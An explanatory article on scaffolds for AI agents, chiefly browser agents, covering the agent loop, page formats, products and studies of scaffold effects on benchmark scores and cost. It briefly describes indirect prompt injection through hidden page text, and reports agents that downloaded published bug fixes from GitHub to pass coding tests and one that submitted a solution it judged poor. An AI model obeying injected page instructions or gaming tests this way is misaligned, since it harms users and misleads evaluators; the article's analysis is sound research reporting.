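# Scaffolding and browser-based AI agents: what the wrapper code adds to capability and to risk

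## What is a scaffold, and how does a browser agent work?

A scaffold, also called a harness or wrapper, is the software around a language model that builds the model's input, runs the actions the model selects and manages its memory. A language model on its own takes in text, and usually images, and returns text. It cannot open a web page or press a button, and it retains nothing between calls unless a program includes that information in the next input. The scaffold handles these tasks with ordinary code, and the model and scaffold together make up an AI agent. In a browser agent, the scaffold controls a web browser, so the agent can read pages, follow links, fill in forms and use accounts the user has already signed in to.

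Browser agents became consumer products in 2025, and by late 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all sold them. The scaffold is worth studying apart from the model because developers can change either without changing the other. The same model can score quite differently in two scaffolds, and the harm a hostile web page can do depends in good part on what the scaffold shows the model and which actions the scaffold will run.

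### The parts of a scaffold

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed how scaffolds affect benchmark results, define the term broadly: it covers the software environment of a deployed model and also the documents that come with it, so a text file of instructions counts as scaffold too. Their inventory is long. The parts that matter for a browser agent are these:

- The system prompt is a block of standing instructions at the head of the model's input. It sets out the job, the rules and the format in which the model must write its actions. Developers sometimes add prepared guidance for one kind of task, such as Anthropic's Skills documents.
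- Tools are functions the model can call by name, such as clicking, running code or reading email. The scaffold supplies a written description of each one.
- The loop runs the chosen action and then calls the model again with the result.
- Context management keeps the input inside the context window, the limited amount of text and images the model can take in at one step. When the record of a task grows too long, the scaffold cuts or summarises the older parts, or keeps documents elsewhere and fetches only the passages that seem relevant.
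- Memory is whatever the scaffold stores outside the context window and brings back later, perhaps in a different task.
- Calls to other models serve many purposes. A scaffold can have a second model summarise a page, or collect several answers and take the majority. It can also have one check an action before it runs, as the safety classifier in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* does.
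- The stopping rule ends the run when the model declares the task finished or when the number of steps reaches a limit.

Agents combine these parts in different ways. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenHands, a widely used open-source agent platform, does it. The scaffold first rewords the user's request and puts the reworded goal into the system prompt, next to the list of permitted actions. It then puts the current page and the record of earlier steps into the user prompt. In an ordinary chatbot, the system prompt typically holds only general guidelines, and the user prompt holds only what the person has typed.

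The model and the scaffold are also not entirely separate, because a company that owns both can train the model inside the scaffold that will later run it. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's models benefit from this when they run in Claude Code, the company's own coding assistant, though they could not establish this from their data.

### The agent loop

Stripped of error handling, the program at the centre of a browser agent is short:

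```
history = [system prompt, tool descriptions, user's task]
repeat up to max_steps times:
    observation = read the current page
    add observation to history
    reply = model(history, shortened to fit the context window)
    add reply to history
    if the action in reply is "finish":
        give the answer to the user and stop
    run the action in the browser
tell the user that the step limit ended the task
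```

Chiang and colleagues trace this cycle to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting". In that paper's notation, the agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far, ending with the newest observation. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, here the language model, produces the next action from that context. The context gets longer at every step, and it is the only link between the agent's earlier actions and its next one.

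OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model from 2021, searched the web to answer questions. In 2022, Yao and colleagues added written reasoning between the actions. They let the model write free text as one of its possible actions, and called each piece of such text a thought. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so affects every later step. In a typical thought, the model breaks the question into parts, or notes that a search has failed and suggests another.

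Their main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. For questions that required facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, the researchers wrote six worked examples by hand and put them in the prompt. The model could use three commands. `search` returned the first five sentences of an article, or a list of similar titles if no article matched. `lookup` returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, much like Ctrl+F in a browser, and `finish` submitted the answer. The researchers capped these runs at seven steps because longer ones did not help. A cap also stops a model that keeps repeating the same thought and action, which was a frequent failure. Yao and colleagues also tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the task is close to what browser agents do now.

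### Booking a train ticket, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Book me the cheapest direct train from York to London on Friday that arrives before noon." The details below are invented, but the work is divided as in the loop above.

The scaffold opens a ticket site and sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the request and an outline of the page. In the outline, the scaffold numbers each element the agent can use: `[3] textbox "From"`, `[4] textbox "To"`, `[5] textbox "Date"`, `[6] button "Search"`. The model returns a sentence of reasoning and one action, `type(3, "York")`. This reply is only text, so nothing has happened in the browser yet. The scaffold checks that the text names a real tool, finds element 3, types "York" into it and adds the exchange to the interaction history, the running record of instructions, observations and actions.

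On the second call, the model receives all of the above plus a new outline, in which the first box now contains "York". That outline is its only evidence that the action worked. After a few more rounds to enter the destination and the date, the model returns `click(6)`.

The results page lists thirty trains, so its outline is far longer than the search form's. The scaffold makes room by replacing the old outlines with a one-line note that the search is done. The model picks the 08:02 train, which costs £34. The 07:31 is cheaper but requires a change at Doncaster, so the model writes that down as its reason and returns `click(41)`.

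If the user has signed in to the site, the booking page includes a name, an address and the last digits of a saved card, which all go into the model's input with the rest of the page. If not, the site shows a login form. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, Claude stops at a login page or a CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it.

On the last page, the model returns a click on "Pay £34". Many scaffolds hold this kind of action until a person approves it. Google told Hindustan Times that its agent asks for confirmation before some sensitive tasks (*Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device*). Once the user approves, the scaffold clicks the button and reads the confirmation page. The model then returns `finish` with the booking reference, and the loop ends.

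In this example, the scaffold automatically sends the page to the model at every step. Other agents give the model a tool for reading the page. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供*, a Japanese trade report, explains that Claude calls a tool to read a page or open an email and receives the content as the result of that call. Both designs put text written by strangers into the same record as the user's request.

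### What the model receives of a page

An observation can take three forms. The scaffold can pass on the page's code, either as the HTML the site sent or as the DOM (document object model), the browser's live version of the page after scripts have run. It can pass on the accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements that browsers make for screen readers. Or it can send a screenshot. The table shows how the search button from the train example would reach the model in each case.

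| Observation | The search button | Present, though a person looking at the page would not see it | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | `<button id="s1" class="btn-lg">Search</button>` | Comments, hidden fields, invisible text, full link addresses, scripts | How the page looks; words inside pictures |
| Accessibility tree | `[6] button "Search"` | Descriptions of images, labels written for screen readers, text further down the page | Colour and most of the layout; pictures without a description |
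| Screenshot | A patch of pixels; the model answers with coordinates to click | Lettering too faint or too small for a person to notice | Link addresses; anything outside the captured area |

Page code is the most complete of the three but also the longest, and much of it is styling and tracking code that is useless for the task. The accessibility tree is much shorter and gives the model element numbers to act on. Its quality depends on the site, since a button the developer never labelled may appear without a name. Screenshots work on any page, including maps and charts that have little useful code behind them, but the model has to judge positions from the image, so a click can land in the wrong place.

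A person and an agent can therefore read different text on the same page. The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* warns of white text on a white background, which a person would miss and an agent would read. Whether the agent can read it depends on the format in which it receives the page. The text is in the page code and normally in the accessibility tree, but it does not appear in a screenshot if the two colours match exactly.

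The difference can also involve the user's own data. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven products in January and February 2026 and found that some gave the agent access to masked input such as passwords, which the screen shows only as dots. The most restrictive products passed the model a limited extract of the page in a fixed format. Most of the least restrictive ones let the agent operate the browser much as a human user would.

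Commercial products often combine formats. Claude Code reads the DOM and the browser's error messages, which helps programmers find out why a page fails. Quick Online Tips' *Claude Chrome Extension* (2026) says that Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, so anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's guide, reports that ChatGPT receives both page text and screenshots as part of the conversation. For captioned YouTube videos, ChatGPT uses the transcript.

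### The forms in which vendors sell browser agents

The main differences between products are where the browser runs and whose logins it holds.

Some vendors build the agent into the browser. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an agentic browser, an ordinary browser window with an assistant in a side panel, where the person and the agent can both work on the same page. Chrome's agent is a Gemini feature called auto browse. On 4 December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google had extended it to subscribers on that tier in the United States and India. Perplexity's Comet was still in use at the end of November 2026, when CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* covered a lawsuit by some of its users. Comet's agent had become more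 expensive by then because browser control now required separate credits, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026).

OpenAI has discontinued ChatGPT Atlas, the best-known product of this type, which it launched in October 2025. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, published by OpenAI, gave 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Atlas still matters for the research literature because several security studies tested it, including one by Roesner and Kohlbrenner.

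An extension adds the agent to a browser the user already has. Claude in Chrome became available on all of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026, and OpenAI expanded its ChatGPT extension on 15 October. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, ChatGPT can read the open tabs in an ordinary chat, and in Work mode it can also control them, for instance to send messages or download files. These extensions act through the user's existing sessions, so an agent can access Gmail or Salesforce without a new login. To do this, the ChatGPT extension needs broad permissions, which OKdiario reports include reading and changing data on every website.

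A remote browser runs on the vendor's computers and can keep working when the user's machine is off. OpenAI introduced one in July 2026, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* reported. In September it launched Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* describes Perplexity's rival product, in which each agent also has its own desktop and browser, with the plugins and permissions the user has installed.

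Coding assistants use browsers too. Claude Code, which programmers run from a command line or a code editor, connects to the Claude in Chrome extension, opens new tabs and uses the browser's logins. A programmer can have it build a web page, test the page in Chrome and fix the problems it finds. Claude Code can also save data from websites to the local disk and upload local files to websites, so a single agent has access to both the user's accounts and local files. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can use the ChatGPT extension in a similar way.

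Desktop apps with a built-in browser fall somewhere between these forms. Anthropic added a browser to its Claude app, and the company's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* explains that this browser opens by itself when a task involves a website. The ChatGPT app also has one, but 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension when a task needs the user's existing profile, open tabs or signed-in sessions.

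### Indirect prompt injection, origins and the same-origin policy

An indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads while working for a user. On the ticket site, the attack could be a sentence in an advertisement addressed to any agent that loads the page. It succeeds when the agent treats that sentence as part of the user's task rather than as data.

Browsers tell websites apart by their origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. In Wang and colleagues' examples, `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html` has the same origin as `page2.html` in the same folder, but a different origin from versions of the address that start with `https`, leave out `www` or use port 8080.

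The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. If a user has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in the next, the malicious site's scripts cannot read the bank's page, even if the malicious site embeds that page in a frame. The policy restricts only what software does automatically, so a person can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another.

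## How much capability does the scaffold add?

A scaffold can determine whether a model finishes a task at all, but swapping one well-built scaffold for another often changes the score by only a few points. Some studies report that changing only the scaffold gave equal accuracy at a hundredth of the cost, or let the model solve far more tasks. Others report no gain distinguishable from chance. The results differ mostly because the studies used different baselines and gave the model different amounts of room in its context window. Nearly all the careful comparisons use coding tasks, which automatic tests can grade, so there is less evidence on browser agents.

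### Large gains over a generalist scaffold

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues used its results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL typically runs a model on each benchmark in two scaffolds, a specialist for that benchmark and a generalist in which the model takes every action, even a web search, by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, the specialist matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. The same group estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the saving would equal roughly two years of progress.

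That figure comes from charts that show the best accuracy each scaffold reaches at each price. A hundredfold price gap may therefore be between different models, since a cheap model in a good scaffold can match an expensive one in a poor scaffold.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in scores. They first converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a one-point gain usually means more near the top of the scale. Going from 94% to 95% adds 0.19 to the logit, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. They then fitted a regression with price and benchmark alone:

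$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \alpha + \beta \ln(\text{price}) + \gamma_{\text{benchmark}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is a separate constant for each benchmark, which allows for differences in difficulty. This version had an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that price and benchmark accounted for about half of the variation after a penalty for the number of terms. Adding a constant for each model to this version raised the adjusted R², and adding a constant for each scaffold instead raised it more.

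Two features of this method favour the scaffold. First, it enters price before the other terms. A model's price per token (a short piece of text, about four characters of English) partly reflects its strength, so the price term may absorb some of what the models would otherwise explain. Second, most specialist scaffolds in the data appear on a single benchmark, where they are usually compared with the HAL generalist. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results are relative to this baseline, and that the other scaffolds would have looked even better against a baseline without tools.

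The generalist scaffold does badly at some kinds of work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects HAL's scores on a small set of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for editing code, and 34% in the generalist. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist. Gaps this wide are as much evidence that the generalist suits the task poorly as that SWE-agent is especially good.

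Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that, on long tasks, scores for models of similar strength often vary at least as much across scaffolds as across models. In one of their examples, six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, when run in one standard scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.5 alone gained 9.5 points when it moved to Claude Code. This comparison depends on which models and scaffolds are chosen. Six models chosen for being at the frontier will have similar scores almost by definition, and nothing ensures that the two scaffolds are equally close in quality. Zhang and colleagues say that an experiment varying both models and scaffolds would refute their claim if it found more variation across models than across scaffolds.

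### Small differences between well-built scaffolds

In February 2026, the research organisation METR published a comparison of commercial scaffolds with the simpler ones it normally uses. It measured each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that makes several calls to the model before every action. One call generates a strategy, others generate possible actions in parallel, and a third group rates those actions. Triframe carries out only the top-rated action.

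METR used the bootstrap, recalculating the results on many random resamples of the data, to see how far chance could explain them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably the better scaffold for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain this. METR first gave Opus 4.5 8 million tokens, then tried 32 million in Claude Code, and the time horizon barely changed. The lack of a user may matter more. Codex and Claude Code are designed for programmers who check the work as it goes, but METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex still often finished by offering the user further help. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

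The data of Gundlach and colleagues also include Claude Code. Claude models did exceptionally well in it on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, compared with scaffolds that include the HAL generalist. But Claude Code looks ordinary next to the loop METR uses for its standard measurements, though that comparison used different tasks.

An agent rarely does the same thing twice, so its results would vary somewhat between runs even if the scaffold stayed the same. Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code; OpenCode, an open-source coding agent; and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a real bug in an open-source project so that a set of tests passes. They then repeated many of the runs without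 changing anything.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning them in the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Four models also ran on a larger set of 445 tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The two scaffolds are designed very differently. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

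Liu and Han also show how a single run can mislead. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap in that run alone. When the two runs were combined, no difference was significant. With only 45 tasks, such a test detects a true 13-point gap about half the time.

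They did find one large and well-measured effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, OpenCode's success rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a minor detail in how the code handled replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended on a truncated reply, and all but one of those attempts failed.

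A second study fits this explanation. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 simulated work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or reviewing expense claims against a policy. It set the reply limit to each model's maximum, and OpenCode scored highest of the seven scaffolds with the same Qwen model. The tasks also differed from those in the first study, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

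Some of the widest gaps between scaffolds in the literature also partly reflect how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model moved them by 29.4. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that comparison scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

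In some other comparisons, the model has a larger effect than the scaffold. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Newer and larger models also generally score higher on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) concludes that scaffolds alone cannot explain that ranking.

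None of this evidence quite meets the test that Zhang and colleagues set, because the models in these comparisons differ widely in strength, but it does weaken their case. If switching to a new scaffold changes no more outcomes than rerunning the old one, many of the published gaps of a few points cannot count as scaffold effects.

### The cost of a solved task

Scaffolds differ more in token use than in accuracy, though one widely quoted figure is probably wrong by a large factor. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%, and changing the scaffold shifted a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, however, the Goose scaffold used 28,142 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used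 1,147,740, about 40 times as many. The ratio was almost the same with the second model, MiniMax M2.5.

The two scaffolds took similar numbers of turns, so each OpenCode turn would have to use far more tokens. But Goose's figure of 28,142 tokens per solved task is hard to believe. Goose solved just under half of the tasks, so it would have used roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt, or about 700 per turn over an average of 18 turns. The minimal mini-SWE-agent sends more than that, about 800, before the task begins. Goose reports only total tokens, without separating input from output. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one probable reason for the gap, although they consider the ratio robust.

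In Harness-Bench, Yao, Tan and colleagues counted all the tokens that passed between each scaffold and the model. OpenCode averaged 331,000 tokens per task, a third more than Goose's 249,000, but cost less, at 24 cents a task against 28 cents for Goose.

Vats and Golev's findings on how the agents failed may be more useful. With both models, agents in Goose mostly stopped without a solution, those in OpenHands more often submitted a wrong one or used up their turns, and those in OpenCode tended to run out of time. Some of this contrast arises because OpenCode, unlike the other two, had no limit on turns. A wrong answer that looks finished takes more checking than an admission of failure, so two scaffolds with equal pass rates can leave a user with different amounts of work.

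Liu and Han calculated cost from the tokens used in each run and the vendor's list prices. The most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36.

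They trace these differences to the fixed instructions sent with every step, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. A light scaffold can use more tokens than a heavier one if the model takes more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because every step resends the growing history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though its instructions were the shortest.

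More expensive scaffolds don't reliably do better work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a scaffold called Nanobot cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw on Harness-Bench but fully completed fewer tasks (24.8% against 31.0%). Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, over which token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score. These differences of two to four times suggest that a hundredfold saving results from the particular baseline and from comparing across models, and that developers shouldn't expect one from changing products.

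### How shortening old results rescues a long task

The scaffold has its clearest large effect when the context window is too small for the task. It must then either end the run or shorten the interaction history (context compaction). Many scaffolds do this by having the model write a summary. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a mechanical rule that requires no extra model call.

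The scaffold keeps every tool result in full in its own memory and builds a new view for the model at each step. If the full prompt would fill less than half of the context window, the view includes everything. Otherwise, the scaffold shows the four newest tool results in full and cuts each older one to its beginning and end, with a marker where the middle was. The permitted length halves each time a result's age doubles, where age is the number of tool results that have arrived since. The scaffold never shortens the task or the model's replies, so any conclusion the model wrote down stays in view even after the scaffold has cut the evidence for it.

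A calculation with invented sizes gives an idea of how much room this creates. Suppose the window holds 20,480 tokens, the instructions and task take 3,000, each reply takes 150 and each tool result takes 1,500. With the full history, ten steps fill $3{,}000 + 10 \times 1{,}650 = 19{,}500$ tokens, and the eleventh does not fit. Now suppose, more simply than in the real rule, that the scaffold cuts every result except the newest four to 512 characters, or about 130 tokens. After $n$ steps the prompt contains

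$$3{,}000 + 150n + 4 \times 1{,}500 + 130(n-4) = 8{,}480 + 280n$$

tokens, which stays within the window until step 42. The agent has four times as many steps in the same space.

Real tool results vary in length, and the gain in practice was smaller. In one run on a bug in Django, a web framework, shortening began at turn 60 and reduced a result of 26,684 characters to 512. Over all the tasks in the tightest window, the number of turns doubled. Lewis used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and ran each task once with the full history and once with the new rules:

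| Context window | Tasks solved with the full history | Tasks solved with shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The gain of 29 tasks in the smallest window is far larger than chance would produce. The gain of 11 in the middle row could be luck (p = 0.06), and there was no gain with the widest window. Shortening recovered about half of what the model lost by working in the smallest window instead of the largest. Three other models also solved more tasks with shortening in the smallest window. One of them, Devstral, went from 22 to 53.

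Lewis also added a detector for repeated or stalled work, which prompts the model to try something else, and some safeguards against badly formed commands. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these additions from those of the changed history. In the tight window, the longer runs used 80.7 million prompt tokens in total, compared with 37.8 million for the shorter runs. Users therefore pay more for the rescued tasks, partly because the agent makes more attempts at each one.

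This helps explain why Liu and Han found so little difference between scaffolds. Their models had context windows large enough for most of the work, and mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens its context, still kept up with Claude Code. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hardest tasks, 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent overflowed the window. But most of these were on tasks that the other two scaffolds also failed, so more room would not have changed the result.

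Compaction can do harm when it removes information the model has not yet seen. Yao, Tan and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot and found 38 in which the scaffold replaced tool results with a compaction notice before the model had seen them. In one of these runs, the model repeatedly read the same source file in small pieces and did not begin writing its solution until its 46th request. Nanobot had kept long stretches of the model's earlier reasoning and discarded the newest evidence, which is close to the reverse of Lewis's rule.

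Context management may also account for the gap between two scores from September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% on the same day in a second scaffold, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparison with other companies' models. The results show that even a leading model can gain 37 points from a scaffold, at least on a long interactive task, although they do not establish which feature made the difference.

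### Does a stronger model need the scaffold less?

A strong model can work around an awkward tool, so the scaffold may matter less as models improve. Harness-Bench partly supports this. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's mean score ranged from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode, a gap of 39.2 points. For the other nine models, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points.

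The transcripts show one reason for Qwen's trouble in Goose. Across 261 runs, the model made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, and 68 of those were to `read` or `read_file`. In Goose, models have to open text files from the command line. The other models did so, but Qwen sometimes failed to adapt. In some tasks it worked out the right decisions but never wrote the required files.

The scaffold makes more difference when a task counts only if every part is finished. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little across scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% to 32%. Yao, Tan and colleagues then chose the best scaffold for each model using some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using a single scaffold for all models, this raised full completion by about 2.6 points and left the average score almost unchanged. They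 ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so by the standard of Liu and Han, some of the smaller gaps are probably noise.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a preregistered prediction that stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting.

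Contrary to the prediction, the effect of scaffolding did not decline steadily as models got stronger. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, gained as much as 28 points from the structured scaffolds. On the same questions, GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, varied by 20.

Two problems make the 28-point gap less certain than it looks. A software fault interrupted many of the Opus runs, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures instead of excluded. The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct version operated a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor, so some of the apparent benefit of planning may come from search.

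Together, the Astra result and the GAIA study make it unsafe to assume that better models will make scaffolds irrelevant. Small mismatches, such as a tool with an unexpected name, hurt weak models more, but even a strong model cannot use information that the scaffold never gives it.

### Training the model for its scaffold

Joint training clearly matters for some models, and Gundlach and colleagues suspected that it helped Claude in Claude Code. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. A study cited in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that training with the scaffold in mind improved agents on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but that agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed.

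The large commercial models show no clear advantage from using their own developers' scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs in Claude Code, against 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about two points, a difference that was not significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the three outside ones. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, when they removed the command line instead, and when they used a release from a year earlier.

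OpenAI's models give a similar result on Harness-Bench. On the general tasks, OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, ranked sixth of seven for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and fifth for Luna. Luna scored highest in Anthropic's Claude Code. On 26 tasks with images or other media, Codex ranked first for Sol and Terra, though chance can strongly affect rankings based on so few tasks. Yao, Tan and colleagues also cite AgencyBench, a benchmark of very long tasks on which proprietary models performed best in their makers' own systems. Perhaps companies now train on so many kinds of tools that the benefit carries over to any competent scaffold, but they have not published enough about their training to check.

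### What changes when a browser agent gets different observations or actions

*AgentOccam* (2024) was an early demonstration that changing the interface alone can raise an agent's score. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a simplified version of each page, removed actions it seldom used well, and kept only the relevant parts of earlier pages in its history. They added no worked examples and no second agent. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, the agent completed 43.1% of tasks, 26.6 percentage points more than a similar agent without these changes. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer models.

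Page length remains a problem for any agent that reads the page's code. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) compared ways of presenting a page to GPT-4o, which has a 128,000-token window, and found that 42% of the raw page snapshots exceeded that limit. A single page can fill a browser agent's window, whereas a coding agent fills its window gradually. The scaffold then has to shorten the page before the model can act. The paper's method shrinks the page code but preserves its structure, so the agent can still refer to an element by its place in the page.

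Screenshots also fill the context window, because the scaffold usually keeps several in the history. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) examined agents that could operate programs on the screen or call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Screenshots used most of the tokens, and the most effective way to save tokens was to keep fewer screenshots, for instance the last two instead of the last four. The scaffold could save more by also dropping the next screenshot after a successful tool call.

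Comparisons of whole scaffolds on browser tasks are rare. HAL includes Online Mind2Web, a test of everyday tasks on live websites, but Gundlach and colleagues combined it with coding and science benchmarks in their regression, so their finding that scaffolds explain more than models is not specific to browser agents. The GAIA study is closer to browsing. It compared three scaffolds, one of which was a browser agent with tools that the others lacked.

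Web access can also inflate a score. In early runs, Liu and Han let their coding agents go online, and the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published fix for the bug from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. A scaffold with a browser would have looked much better than one without, even though the model was no better at fixing bugs.

### Websites that offer tools to agents

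A website can reduce how much of this reading the agent has to do. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets a page declare functions that an agent can call directly. The ticket site from the earlier example could offer a function that takes two stations and a date and returns a list of trains. The agent would then make one call instead of filling in three boxes, pressing a button and reading a long results page.

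The clearest figures come from *webMCP* (2025), which tests its own format for adding structured information to a page. They measure that format, not the browser standard of the same name. Over 1,890 model calls, the format used 67.6% fewer tokens on average than conventional browser automation. Token use fell from 3,228 to 692 for shopping tasks and from 1,390 to 646 for logins. Rated response quality dropped slightly, from 98.8% to 97.9%, and logins took about a fifth longer.

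Those results are evidence of lower cost but not of greater capability. The tests measured the quality of responses rather than whether the agent completed a purchase, and the conventional methods already scored near the top of the scale. The test pages were also very short. Many real pages in *Beyond Pixels* were at least forty times as long as the shopping example, so a structured format could save far more on them if their owners supplied good descriptions.

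An agent also has to use the tools it receives. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, about a quarter of the tasks had no suitable tool. Even a model with extended reasoning called a suitable tool in fewer than a quarter of the remaining tasks, and clicked through the program as usual in the others. With the media player VLC, nearly every task had a suitable tool, but neither of the two models tested ever called one.

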